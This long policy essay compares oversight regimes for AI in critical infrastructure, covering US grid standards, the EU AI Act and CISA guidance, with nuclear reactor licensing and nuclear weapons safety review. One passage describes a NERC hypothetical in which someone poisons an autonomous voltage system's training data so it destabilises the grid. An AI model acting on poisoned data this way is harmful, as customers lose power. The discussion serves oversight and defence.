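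The process is also slow. Drafting of revised cyber security standards for virtualisation, which means running several simulated computers on one physical machine, began in 2016. NERC asked FERC to approve the standards in July 2024. FERC approved them in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). Utilities need some of this time to change their equipment safely, but an AI developer may replace a model several times before a standard takes effect.

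FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), the order approving those standards, also addresses concerns about the phrase "per system capability". The phrase would have created a self-implementing exception, which a company could apply without first asking the regulator. The same problem arises when a military service decides for itself whether its weapon is exempt from senior review.

### Does any US grid standard cover AI?

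None of NERC's standards deals specifically with AI that controls the grid. A February 2026 post on the industry site Energy Central pointed out that almost all of NERC's security standards predate generative AI and neither permit nor forbid it. The post added that utilities still can't use AI wherever they like, and that the big question is what new risks AI brings to systems that monitor or control the grid.

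The data-centre order will not close the gap, because the new standards would not govern what a utility may let an AI model do in its control room. The order concerns the electricity that computers consume, because FERC found that NERC had documented several disturbances in which such loads caused or contributed to instability. The new standards could make AI data centres less disruptive to the grid.

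In July 2025, NERC surveyed the industry about 34 risks for its *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026), including an attack on AI tools. In NERC's hypothetical scenario, someone corrupts the data used to train an autonomous voltage system. The system then repeatedly changes the settings of several transformers, and the grid becomes so unstable that some customers lose power. The survey also listed slow regulation as a risk.

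The scenario assumes an attacker, but a model that misclassifies an unusual storm could move the same transformers without any tampering. The survey's entry on AI does not cover that case, and the roadmap's recommendations do not include a standard for AI. They focus on stronger log-in checks, encrypted communications and cloud services, which is defensible because NERC judged that basic security measures would reduce many risks at once.

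Much of the grid falls outside the strictest standards, which apply to equipment whose loss would have a medium or high impact on the system. Most control equipment now belongs to lower categories. NERC proposed new rules for low-impact systems in December 2024, and the final rule appeared in the Federal Register (2026) in March. An AI system managing thousands of small solar farms or batteries could therefore have a large combined effect even though each site faced only light rules. Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice president, told the American Public Power Association that the operating environment "is evolving faster than the scope and cadence of standards development".

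NERC also sees advantages in AI. Its *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* focuses on how AI could support reliability, but the Energy Department had asked about that, so the reply is weak evidence of bias. Still, NERC would write limits on AI while drawing on expertise from companies that hope to benefit from it.

### The Homeland Security board

The United States briefly had an advisory body for AI across all critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security announced its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in April 2024, under an executive order President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The board's 22 members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, and the heads of an airline, an oil company and a defence contractor. Civil rights leaders, academics, a governor and a mayor were also members.

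Company executives held more than half of the board's seats, and critics objected that firms selling AI would be advising the government on how to restrain it. The argument for including them was that the developers knew their models best and the infrastructure companies knew where a failure would do harm. But the board could have gotten that knowledge by calling them as witnesses, without giving them a say in its advice.

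In November 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security published a framework developed with its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. It divided responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. Operators, for example, were to keep people involved in consequential decisions and monitor how AI performed. The framework was voluntary, and the board had no power to inspect a system or stop its use.

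The board lasted less than a year. On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the department ended all memberships on its advisory committees, and Trump revoked Biden's executive order. Congress did not have to vote because an executive order had created the board. FERC is harder to remove this way because its powers come from statute.

### Guidance for industrial control systems

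Operators can still consult the guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025, much of which would also make a good checklist for reviewers. The agencies advise operators to ask first whether they need AI, since an established tool may do the same job with less complexity. If operators choose AI, the agencies recommend testing it away from live equipment, moving to more realistic trials as it matures, and only then connecting it to a working system.

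The agencies are most cautious about giving AI control. They write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. Operators should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and staff should practise working without the AI so that they keep the skill.

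Another recommendation is to compare a system's false-alarm rate with how often real faults occur. Suppose one sensor reading in 1,000 indicates a real fault, and the AI catches every fault but wrongly flags 1% of healthy readings. Out of 100,000 readings, it would correctly flag 100 and wrongly flag 999. The supplier could truthfully advertise a 1% false-alarm rate even though about 10 in every 11 alarms would be false.

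The guidance offers less help with proving that an AI system is safe. The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, that AI may not meet the safety standards required in infrastructure, and that auditors may struggle to trace its decisions. They also call it an open question whether tools for explaining AI are good enough for industrial use. A regulator that asked for a safety case today would therefore have no settled standard for judging it.

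The guidance is voluntary and includes no independent check on whether operators follow it. Each operator writes its own rules, runs its own tests and decides whether the results are good enough. BP, Cisco and several security companies contributed to the guidance, which probably made its advice more practical.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024, a binding law, treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Sharma and Pursiainen describe a safety component as one whose failure could endanger health, safety or property and seriously disrupt operations. A program that only forecasts next week's demand would usually fall outside this category.

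The company that develops a high-risk system, or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, is its provider. The provider must:

- manage risks throughout the system's life;
- use suitable training data and keep technical documentation;
- design the system to record events, so that others can trace what happened;
- make it accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose;
- allow people to oversee it effectively;
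- monitor it after release and report serious incidents.

The organisation that uses the system must also follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not prohibit full automation, as Sharma and Pursiainen note, but it calls for safeguards such as built-in limits that the system cannot override.

For AI systems used in critical infrastructure, Article 43 of the Act requires the provider to check before release that the system meets these requirements. No outside assessor is needed, although some biometric systems do require one. The provider reviews its own documentation and quality controls, signs a declaration of conformity and registers the system with the national authorities. This is quicker and cheaper than an outside assessment, and qualified assessors are scarce. But it means the regulator delegates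 the whole pre-release check to the provider and can examine the system only afterwards.

National market surveillance authorities can demand documents, order corrections and have a system withdrawn. They can also act against a system that follows the rules but still presents a risk. A company that breaches its main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it.

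The duties were due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. They will generally apply to a system already in use by then only if its design changes significantly. This gives utilities some incentive to install systems early, though utilities owned by public authorities must comply by a later deadline even if their systems do not change.

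The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover the tank-hunting drone. It still covers the civilian use of software sold to both an army and a civilian utility. The EU's separate powers over general-purpose models apply to the companies that develop those models, not to a utility's decision to connect one to a grid.

### Could anyone refuse the grid system?

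The control-room AI described earlier can disconnect customers and reroute power without an operator's approval. Before using it, a utility in the United States would have to apply its ordinary procedures for security and changes to critical computers. A NERC standard also requires major grid operators to have certified human operators in their control rooms. That would prevent a utility from dismissing its control-room staff, but it would not necessarily stop the software from acting before they could respond.

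One existing standard comes close to requiring advance approval. It covers remedial action schemes, which automatically detect certain conditions and respond by, for example, disconnecting a power station or a group of customers. Before switching on a new or functionally modified scheme, the owner must submit it to the reliability coordinator, an organisation that monitors a wide area of the grid. If the coordinator finds a reliability problem, the owner must resolve it and obtain approval.

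The AI system would need this approval if it counts as a remedial action scheme, which is defined as responding to predetermined conditions. Engineers can list those conditions in advance, but the AI might respond to patterns it has learned, some of which no engineer has described. The utility could therefore argue that the definition doesn't cover its AI, even though the system's unpredictability makes a review more important. NERC could remove the doubt by extending the definition to any software that disconnects customers or reconfigures the network by itself.

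Even then, the coordinator's review would be narrow. Section 215 covers the reliability of the bulk power system, which excludes local distribution, and does not authorise NERC or FERC to set standards for the safety of electrical facilities or services. A coordinator could reject a scheme that might destabilise the region, but would have less reason to object to one that kept the region stable by cutting power to a district with a hospital. State regulators oversee local distribution and can refuse to let a utility charge customers for a project, but that decision is about money and may come after the utility has installed the system.

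In the EU, the rules for AI in critical infrastructure depend first on whether the AI is a safety component. A system that disconnects customers to protect equipment seems to qualify. But the AI Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that the infrastructure does not need in order to function, so a utility might argue that its AI is not a safety component because the network can no longer run without it. It would be strange to exempt a system because a city depends on it too heavily, and regulators could prevent that reading through guidelines.

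If the system qualifies, the utility or its supplier must assess it before use. A utility that built the software for its own use would therefore assess its own system. No public authority would have to approve the system first, though one could order its withdrawal later.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Rule written for AI in grid control | None | AI Act, from 2 December 2027 |
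| Check before use | The utility, and a reliability coordinator if the system counts as a remedial action scheme | The provider |
| Who could refuse it in advance | Possibly the coordinator, on grounds of reliability | No outside body under the AI Act |
| After a failure | Fines if the company broke a standard | Fines, corrections or withdrawal |

The American system has a possible veto but no rules about AI. The EU has such rules and could add a veto fairly easily. The Act allows the European Commission to require outside assessment for critical infrastructure without a new law, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether enough assessors exist. Limiting the requirement to AI that can act on the grid without approval would keep the number of assessments small.

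### Sector regulators or one body for every sector?

A single body could oversee AI in all critical infrastructure, or each sector's regulator could add AI to its existing work. Sector regulators have the better claim to the final decision. A reviewer of an AI system for the grid must understand how the AI works, but must also know how quickly a transformer overheats and which customers can safely lose power. Sector regulators also have legal powers, and they may already have to approve related equipment. AI in a nuclear plant, for instance, falls under the regulator that licenses the reactor.

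Sector regulators vary a great deal in quality. American water systems have no equivalent of NERC. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to have states check the cyber security of public water systems during routine inspections, but it withdrew the policy after several states and water associations challenged it in court. Leaving AI to the sector regulators would therefore give the grid some protection and the water supply very little.

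A single oversight body would help where sectors share the same problem. A power company, a waterworks and a railway may all use software based on one model, and a flaw in that model could affect all three on the same day. Separate regulators might each see one puzzling incident, while a single body could connect them. It could also hire a team of AI specialists that no small regulator could afford. It would depend less on the goodwill of any one industry, although AI companies deal with every sector and could become its most persistent lobbyists.

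Such a body might know a lot about AI but too little about pumps and power lines. It might approve a model that performs well in general tests but fails on a particular network. A queue of applications from every sector could also delay useful systems, including ones that prevent blackouts. If the body were created by executive order, a new president could abolish it as quickly as the Homeland Security board was abolished.

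Oversight could be divided between a central technical body, which would test models, collect incident reports and set common evidence requirements, and sector regulators, which would decide whether a system was safe in their own settings. The EU has part of this arrangement, with one law for all sectors and national authorities to enforce it. The central body's warnings would need some legal force, since a regulator under pressure from its industry could otherwise ignore them. In the United States, Congress would also have to assign responsibility for grid safety, because section 215 excludes it from the authority of both NERC and FERC.

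## Reactor licensing and its independent expert committee

An American utility could connect AI to its control room without outside approval, but to start up a nuclear reactor it needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an agency led by five commissioners. Before the NRC licenses a plant, a separate group of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, studies the design and publishes an opinion. The committee has no power to stop a reactor. Congress made it permanent by law in 1957, after the regulator at the time had kept the committee's doubts about one reactor from the public.

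### The dispute over the Fermi reactor

Before the NRC existed, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. It appointed a group of safety advisers in 1947 and merged it with a second group in 1953 to form the committee, according to the NRC's *ACRS History*. The physicist Edward Teller, who led the first group, later said the group had been about as popular, and as necessary, as a traffic cop. The committee's reports were internal, so the commission could disregard them without having to explain why.

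In January 1956 a group of utilities that included Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor cooled by liquid sodium on Lake Erie. The plant, later named after Enrico Fermi, was within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo (Nuclear News, 2023). The committee told the commission that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. It also doubted that the company could answer its questions before the planned start-up and recommended more experiments.

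According to *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026), one of the commissioners, Thomas Murray, then told the congressional committee for atomic energy about the report. The commission would give Congress a copy only if Congress kept it confidential, and it refused the governor of Michigan's request for one. In August 1956 the commissioners voted three to one to let construction begin, with Murray against. The permit required the company to resolve the safety questions before it could operate the plant. This requirement was a real safeguard, but it is harder to refuse a licence for a reactor once it has been built.

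Congressional staff then proposed to make the committee permanent and publish its reports. The commission objected that publicity would make the advisers less frank, and an insurance executive worried that experts would not want to serve if their reports became controversial. The staff thought it unreasonable to assume that experts would change their findings because the public could read them. Congress agreed with its staff. The 1957 law required the committee to review every commercial reactor application and required its reports to be public, except for classified parts. The head of General Electric's reactor business supported the change, and so did insurers, who would have to pay for some of the damage if a reactor failed.

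The law came too late to stop the Fermi plant, though the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards did review the company's later request to operate it. Its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) concerned running the reactor at very low power. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked coolant flow and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt. The committee had warned that too little was known about the design, but it had not predicted that particular fault.

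### How a licence review works

A modern review has seven steps:

1. The company submits an application. Its safety analysis describes the site and the design, works through possible accidents and explains how the plant would withstand them.
2. NRC staff check the analysis against the regulations, question the company and draft a safety evaluation.
3. The advisory committee studies the draft. Some members usually discuss the details in a subcommittee before the full committee meets and issues a public letter.
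4. The staff reply to any recommendations and finish their evaluation. If they and the committee still disagree, the commissioners decide.
5. The NRC holds a hearing, and possibly a second one if people affected by the plant contest the application.
6. The commissioners grant or refuse the permit or licence.
7. Inspectors check the plant once it is running. Two of them typically work on site, and others visit during the year.

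Some companies go through the licensing steps twice, first for a construction permit and then for an operating licence. Others apply for a combined licence that covers both.

The committee can have up to 15 members, who serve four-year terms. It had 12 in 2023 and has had nine over the past year. Members specialize in different aspects of reactor safety and plant operation. They review the design as a whole, while the staff mostly check whether each part complies with the rules. Members work part-time, for no more than 130 days a year. Candidates may have to sell shares or give up contracts, according to PolicyRisk's *Join NRC's Unpaid Nuclear Safety Brain Trust*, a summary of a 2026 vacancy notice. Despite that title, members are paid, and they received an average of about $70,000 each in 2023.

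The committee's advice does not bind the NRC, but the staff must publicly explain what they will change in response or why they disagree. This works much like a duty to respond, which legally requires a body to accept advice or explain in writing why not. In its report for the 2023 fiscal year, the committee said that the NRC had adopted or would adopt about 85% of its recommendations in full and the rest in part. The committee calculated this figure itself, and it counted requests for clearer wording the same as demands for new safety systems. It has also won larger changes. In 1959, it declined to call a proposed reactor at Piqua, Ohio, safe without a stronger containment system, and the applicant agreed to install one.

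#### The NuScale review

NuScale Power applied in December 2016 for approval of a small reactor design, and the committee finished its main report in July 2020. Between 2016 and 2020 the committee discussed NuScale at 40 meetings and wrote 27 reports. It concluded that a company could build and run the reactor without undue risk, but it listed several unresolved problems and asked to look at them again. One was that boron, which restrains the nuclear reaction by absorbing neutrons, could become diluted in the cooling water, and the reactor might then restart after a shutdown.

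In 2022 NuScale applied again with a version that raised the output of each module from 50 to 77 megawatts. By then it had changed the design to deal with the problems, and the committee recommended approval. The review had therefore improved the reactor before anyone built one.

The committee does not publish the cost of individual reviews. Bowen and colleagues divided its yearly budgets by the number of reports and got an average of $183,000 to $245,000 per report. At that rate, the 27 NuScale reports would have cost about $5 million to $6.6 million. The true figure could be quite different because some reports take far more work than others. The estimate also leaves out what NuScale and the NRC staff spent on preparing for meetings and answering questions.

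### The 18-month limit

*Executive Order 14300*, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, directs the NRC to decide any application to build and operate a new reactor within 18 months, and any application to keep an existing one running within a year. The NRC may pause these deadlines only if the applicant is at fault. To enforce them, the NRC must cap the hourly fees it charges applicants, so a late review would cost the agency money. The order also cuts the advisory committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum and requires it to concentrate on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues.

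The case for a limit is that excessive caution also does harm. According to the order, the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, but only two of those authorised since then have entered commercial operation. A country without enough nuclear power burns other fuels, and their pollution makes people ill. The NRC also charges applicants by the hour, so longer reviews cost them more. The eight combined licences it has issued since 2000 took an average of 85 months, or about seven years.

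Slow regulators were only part of the reason for the delay. The utility behind one Virginia project changed its choice of reactor in 2010 and changed it back in 2013, which lengthened the review. Eight projects received combined licences, but only one, Vogtle in Georgia, has produced working reactors. A faster review might have saved some of the other seven by lowering their costs, but it would not have solved all the problems of building large reactors.

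The advisory committee also caused little of the delay. For the combined licences, Bowen and colleagues found an average of 2.5 months between the staff's draft evaluation and the committee's report, or about 3% of the total time. For two recent construction permits, the share was around 11%. These figures are close to a minimum because they exclude earlier meetings, and one Texas project had 22 subcommittee meetings. Co-author Richard Meserve is a former NRC chairman and may be inclined to defend its methods, but the dates are public and anyone can check them. The committee's share would grow if the rest of the review became faster. In an 18-month review, 2.5 months would be about 14%.

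### What the NRC has changed since the order

By May 2026 the NRC had made some fast decisions. It had renewed the Robinson plant's licence in less than 12 months and issued a construction permit for TerraPower's Natrium plant, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear EOs* (2026). Natrium uses sodium coolant, as the Fermi reactor did. The NRC had also completed five of its 27 planned new rules.

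In March the NRC approved an optional new route to a licence. *Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell, 2026) explains that this route relies more on probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely different chains of failures are and how much harm they would do. In October the NRC finished a rule that lets applicants reuse test data from reactor projects run by the Pentagon or the Department of Energy. Some critics fear that secrecy could keep part of this evidence from civilian scrutiny. The NRC answered that it would still review each application independently (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*).

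Hearings will be faster too. Rules published on 3 November 2026 set deadlines for contested cases and sort them into three tracks, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The most complex applications will usually follow an 18-month schedule. The NRC dropped a proposal that would have restricted representation by non-lawyers and made it harder for local groups to take part.

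The largest change is still a proposal, a 553-page document covering how companies site, build, operate and close reactors. The order required the NRC to finish its new rules by 23 November 2026. But in July NRC chairman Ho Nieh expected the commissioners to consider the final version around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to POWER magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

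#### A smaller role for the committee

On 17 November 2026 the NRC published a rule limiting the committee to the reviews that it believes the law requires. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) lists the main changes:

- The committee must have at least seven members. The law sets no minimum.
- The NRC will no longer send it every application to renew a licence.
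- It loses its regular reviews of the NRC's safety research.
- It can no longer recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days.
- Its reviews will not cover emergency planning outside the plant or protection against attack.

The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. The NRC used a fast procedure meant for changes it considers uncontroversial.

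Some of this is sensible. The committee had reviewed 89 licence renewals by July 2025, and Bowen and colleagues, who want to protect the committee, agree that it need not review every renewal. The committee recommended action on only one of the six site permits issued since 2000. Its chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the rule, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

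The limits on subject matter are harder to defend. In 1966 the committee warned that reactor owners had paid too little attention to planning for accidents, and the government eventually set minimum requirements for emergency plans. Under the new rule, the committee would examine emergency plans for the area outside the plant only if the commissioners asked. Losing the 90-day answer also matters, because that requirement made the NRC deal with problems it had not chosen to raise.

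The dispute now is mostly about who decides whether an issue is novel. If the commissioners decide, they will rely on advice from staff who may not want their work second-guessed. A lawyer for General Electric made this argument to Congress in 1962 and proposed that the committee choose its own cases. Bowen and colleagues reach the same conclusion. This seems the better arrangement, because the committee could skip routine reviews and still examine the difficult ones.

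Congress may settle the matter with a bill that would change the committee's role. The House passed the bill in November (Keith, 2026, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*), and it now awaits action in the Senate. Its sponsor wants the committee to focus on new, safety-significant questions of reactor design that it has not already considered (EIN Presswire, *Energy Subcommittee Advances Six Bills to Support Safe and Reliable Nuclear Power*). Jeffrey Merrifield, a former commissioner, told the House that nobody behind the legislation wanted to abolish the committee.

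### Does a deadline make reactors less safe?

The NRC can meet the 18-month deadline by refusing the licence if the evidence is still incomplete. Refusal may be difficult when the president wants many more reactors and has already dismissed one commissioner. In 1956, the Fermi committee advised waiting for more experiments. Under the order, a reviewer who wanted to wait would have to show that the applicant was at fault or recommend refusal, even though a new design may raise questions that nobody could have answered earlier.

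The NRC also has fewer staff. Its spokesman said in March 2026 that it had 500 fewer employees than before Trump's inauguration (NEPM, *In Plymouth visit, feds field questions on Pilgrim nuclear plant inspections*, 2026). Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the agency had met its recent targets because it was mostly handling one application at a time, and that he expected trouble when several arrived together for different technologies (EIN Presswire, *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*). He also said the agency was losing its most experienced staff and replacing them with interns and fellows.

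Another commissioner, Douglas Weaver, replied that the NRC was changing its methods, not just doing the old work faster. Some evidence suggests that reviews can safely speed up when a design repeats. Kairos Power's first Hermes reactor took 18.4 months to go from an accepted application to a final safety evaluation, while Hermes 2, a reactor of the same type, took 10.2 months. The committee took part in both reviews, which came before the order. An 18-month limit may therefore suit a repeated design better than a new one.

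Cuts to inspection would add to the risk, because inspectors can catch what a hurried review missed. NRC staff have proposed cutting annual inspection hours by 40%, according to an internal document reported in *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026). The inspectors based permanently at each plant would stay. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, pointed to Japan, where the government and the operator of the Fukushima plant had colluded for years before the 2011 meltdown, and the operator's self-inspections had overlooked safety problems.

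The new system has proved to be fast, but the reactors it licenses will need to operate for years before anyone can compare their safety with that of older plants.

### AI inside nuclear plants

The nuclear regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada propose to judge AI largely by the safety principles they already apply to other equipment. Their joint paper, published in September 2024, advises developers and operators but creates no new legal duties. It ties the level of scrutiny to the consequences of failure and to how much the AI does without a person. A program that adjusted the flow of coolant by itself would need far more evidence than one that searches maintenance records. The regulators also want developers to consider how staff will work with the AI and to keep checking it as the software and its data change.

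This is a better basis for deciding what to review than the Pentagon's directive, which sorts weapons mainly by how they choose targets. But an American plant's operator makes the first judgment about its own AI. It can change its equipment without prior approval if its own evaluation finds that the change meets certain criteria, such as not making an accident more than minimally more likely. Otherwise it must ask the NRC to amend its licence. The evaluation is especially hard for a model that has learned from data, because engineers have no settled way to calculate how often it will fail.

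An amendment would not necessarily reach the advisory committee either. Since 1962 the committee has reviewed amendments only when the commissioners considered it advisable, and the November rule removes the wording in NRC regulations that allows these referrals. The commissioners could still request a special review, and the committee has relevant experience from advising on digital control systems. Without such a request, it would mostly review AI designed into new reactors. Existing American plants are about 42 years old on average, and any AI installed in them will be added to a reactor the committee reviewed long ago.

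## Safety regulators inside the military: US nuclear weapons and British aircraft

The committee that reviews American reactors has influence mainly because the public can read its letters. Armed forces can seldom publish the evidence on a weapon's safety, since the same details may show an enemy how to defeat it, so they carry out most safety reviews themselves. A government can still get outside review by giving independent experts security clearances, as the United States did for a study of its nuclear weapons in 1990. After a military aircraft caught fire in 2006, Britain kept its safety regulator inside the Ministry of Defence but separated it from the people who run and buy the aircraft.

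### Safety standards for US nuclear weapons

The Department of Energy designs and builds American nuclear weapons, and the Pentagon deploys them. Both are responsible for safety, which the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2009) calls "dual-Agency judgment". Reviewers therefore work under two secretaries, whereas the officials who approve autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 all answer to the Secretary of Defense.

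The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Standards, Policy, and Criteria* (1996) lists four standards. Each calls for "positive measures", which are design features, devices or procedures that exist mainly for safety. The measures must:

1. stop a weapon from producing a nuclear explosion if it is in an accident or an aircraft has to drop it;
2. prevent anyone from deliberately arming, launching or releasing a weapon without proper orders;
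3. prevent the same things from happening by mistake;
4. keep weapons secure.

The Pentagon has since revised the standards to include cyber security, according to its *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*.

The standards contain no probabilities. Separate numerical limits date from 1968 and are often called the Walske criteria, after the Pentagon official who issued them.

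| Situation | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and handling, before anyone sends the signals that arm the weapon | 1 in a billion that it detonates during its lifetime |
| An accident, such as a fire or a plane crash | 1 in a million per accident that it detonates |
| The weapon's conventional explosive goes off at a single point | 1 in a million that the nuclear yield exceeds the equivalent of 4 pounds of TNT |

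In a stockpile of 4,000 weapons, the first limit allows a combined chance of about 1 in 250,000 that any of them will ever detonate in normal conditions. Accidents are the greater worry. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. If each had carried a one-in-a-million risk, the chance of at least one nuclear explosion would have been about 1 in 31,000. The real risk was higher, because many of the weapons predated the limits. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina, and one of its bombs went through most of its arming steps before a simple low-voltage switch prevented the last one.

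Engineers can't burn or drop enough weapons to confirm such small probabilities, so they rely on the design. Since the late 1970s they have put the electrical parts that set off the explosive behind a barrier. Two switches, called strong links, keep power out until each receives a distinctive signal that a short circuit is very unlikely to produce. Other parts, called weak links, fail early in a fire and disable the weapon before the heat can damage the strong links.

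This kind of limit is easier to apply to a switch than to AI. Engineers know at what temperature a weak link fails, but they have no theory that predicts how target-recognition software will fail in unfamiliar conditions. Reviewers could still set such a limit for the simple devices around the AI, such as a mechanical stop that keeps a ship's gun from pointing at the shore.

### The groups that study each weapon

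A Nuclear Weapon System Safety Group studies each type of weapon periodically throughout its life. Under Department of Defense rules from the 1990s, the military department that operates the weapon convenes and runs the group and chooses its chair. The group judges whether the weapon meets the four standards and drafts rules for handling it. It can also draft rules that let operations continue despite a known vulnerability.

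The procedure has some good safeguards against groupthink. An older U.S. Air Force instruction requires an independent technical analysis and separates the voting members from the permanent technical advisers. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Studies, Operational Safety Reviews and Safety Rules* covers how to handle a minority report and how the service should record its own position if it disagrees with the group. A dissenting engineer's argument should therefore reach senior officials even if the engineer is outvoted.

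Energy Department staff also take part. If the two departments disagree, their staffs first try to settle the matter. If they can't, the Energy Department refers it to the head of its nuclear weapons agency and, if necessary, to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a body of senior officials from both departments (Department of Energy, 2009).

However, under the rules from the 1990s, the groups have "no oversight responsibility". They advise the service that convened them, which must also keep the weapon ready for war. A danger can remain for years after a group has accurately described it.

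### The Drell panel

In spring 1990, the American weapons laboratories recommended that the air force stop loading a short-range missile, the SRAM-A, onto bombers waiting on runways. They also asked for urgent changes to nuclear artillery shells in Europe. In May, Energy Department officials admitted to the Senate Armed Services Committee that several types of warhead had safety problems, but insisted that all were now safe. Testimony from the directors of the three laboratories undercut that assurance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990).

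People inside the government had long known about some of these dangers. In 1974 Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' electrical systems, warned that older weapons carried by aircraft should be better protected or retired. In 1980 a bomber loaded with SRAM-A missiles burned for about three hours at an air base in North Dakota, and a strong wind happened to blow the flames away from the missiles. The air force kept SRAM-As on alert for another decade.

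The House Armed Services Committee responded by appointing three physicists to study the matter: Sidney Drell of Stanford University, who led the panel; John Foster, a former director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory; and Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate at the University of California, Berkeley. All three had long advised the government or worked for it, so they understood the secret evidence and had the clearances to read it. They did not run the weapons programme and had no need to defend its past decisions.

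The panel published its findings in December 1990 in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*. Only about half the stockpile had the modern electrical protection, and about a quarter had the type of explosive that is much less likely to go off in a crash or fire. New computer calculations also showed that an accidental nuclear detonation was more likely for some warheads than designers had believed. By then the government had taken the SRAM-A off its alert bombers (Drell, Foster and Townes, *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, 1990).

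The panel also worried about the navy's new Trident II missile. Its warheads sat around a rocket motor whose propellant could detonate, and all of them used the more sensitive explosive. An accident while loading the missile could scatter plutonium, and the panel could not rule out a nuclear yield. The navy had accepted this design because safer materials would have reduced the missile's range or the number of warheads it could carry.

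The government retired many of the weapons that worried the panel. A later assessment in the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* found that the retirements had helped resolve most of the panel's concerns. The end of the Cold War made these decisions much easier, so the panel deserves only part of the credit. The navy kept its W88 warhead, which still uses the more sensitive explosive.

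The laboratories had found some of the faults before the panel did, but the panel gave Congress a judgment from outside the dispute and published the unclassified part. Because the panel was temporary, its three scientists could not return each year to check whether anyone had followed their advice. They also could not order changes.

### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

Congress created a permanent board to oversee safety at the plants that make and maintain nuclear weapons. In the 1980s a House subcommittee found many hazards to workers and nearby residents at these plants, and described the safety programme as a failure (the Los Angeles Times' *Workers' Lives Imperiled, House Panel Says*). The Energy Department both ran the plants and regulated them, much as the old Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and regulated reactors. The law creating the board passed in September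 1988 (Sosson, 2026, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*).

The DNFSB has five seats. The president appoints its members from civilian life, with the Senate's consent. They must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. The board covers the plants, including their work assembling and dismantling weapons, but has no authority over weapons in the military's custody.

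The board's main power is to send formal recommendations to the Energy Secretary. It cannot close a plant or fine a contractor. The Secretary has 45 days to accept or reject a recommendation in writing. If the Secretary accepts it, the department must produce a plan for carrying it out. If the Secretary rejects it, the board can reaffirm its advice, and the Secretary must then explain the final decision to Congress. The board makes its recommendations public unless they are classified. It must alert the president if a danger is severe and imminent.

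This duty to respond is stronger than the one for the reactor committee, because it has a deadline and involves Congress. It still leaves the decision to the Secretary, who must also meet the military's demand for weapons. That is reasonable for plants already in operation, since closing one suddenly may be dangerous. It would be less suitable for a new system that could do irreversible harm, because delaying first use is usually less disruptive than shutting down a working plant.

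#### The dispute over access

The 1988 law required the Energy Department to give the board ready access to the facilities, people and information the board considered necessary. In May 2018 the department issued an order that interpreted this duty narrowly. The order excluded many lower-hazard facilities from the board's oversight and let the department withhold documents about decisions it had not yet made. It also treated the safety of workers inside a plant as largely outside the board's remit.

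The department argued that the order clarified responsibilities and would reduce distractions for its contractors. Officials may also write more candidly in early drafts if an overseer cannot read them. The Atomic Energy Commission made the same argument against publishing its advisers' reports. But a board that sees a plan only after the department has approved it has less chance of changing it. The board objected, and Congress largely agreed. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020, Congress required that the board have "prompt and unfettered access" and made clear that its work included workers' safety. The department then revised its order.

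#### The missing members

Members had often stayed on after their terms expired until they were replaced. The same act ended this practice in most cases, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). The rule keeps membership from depending on informal extensions, but it also lets the president weaken the board by leaving seats empty.

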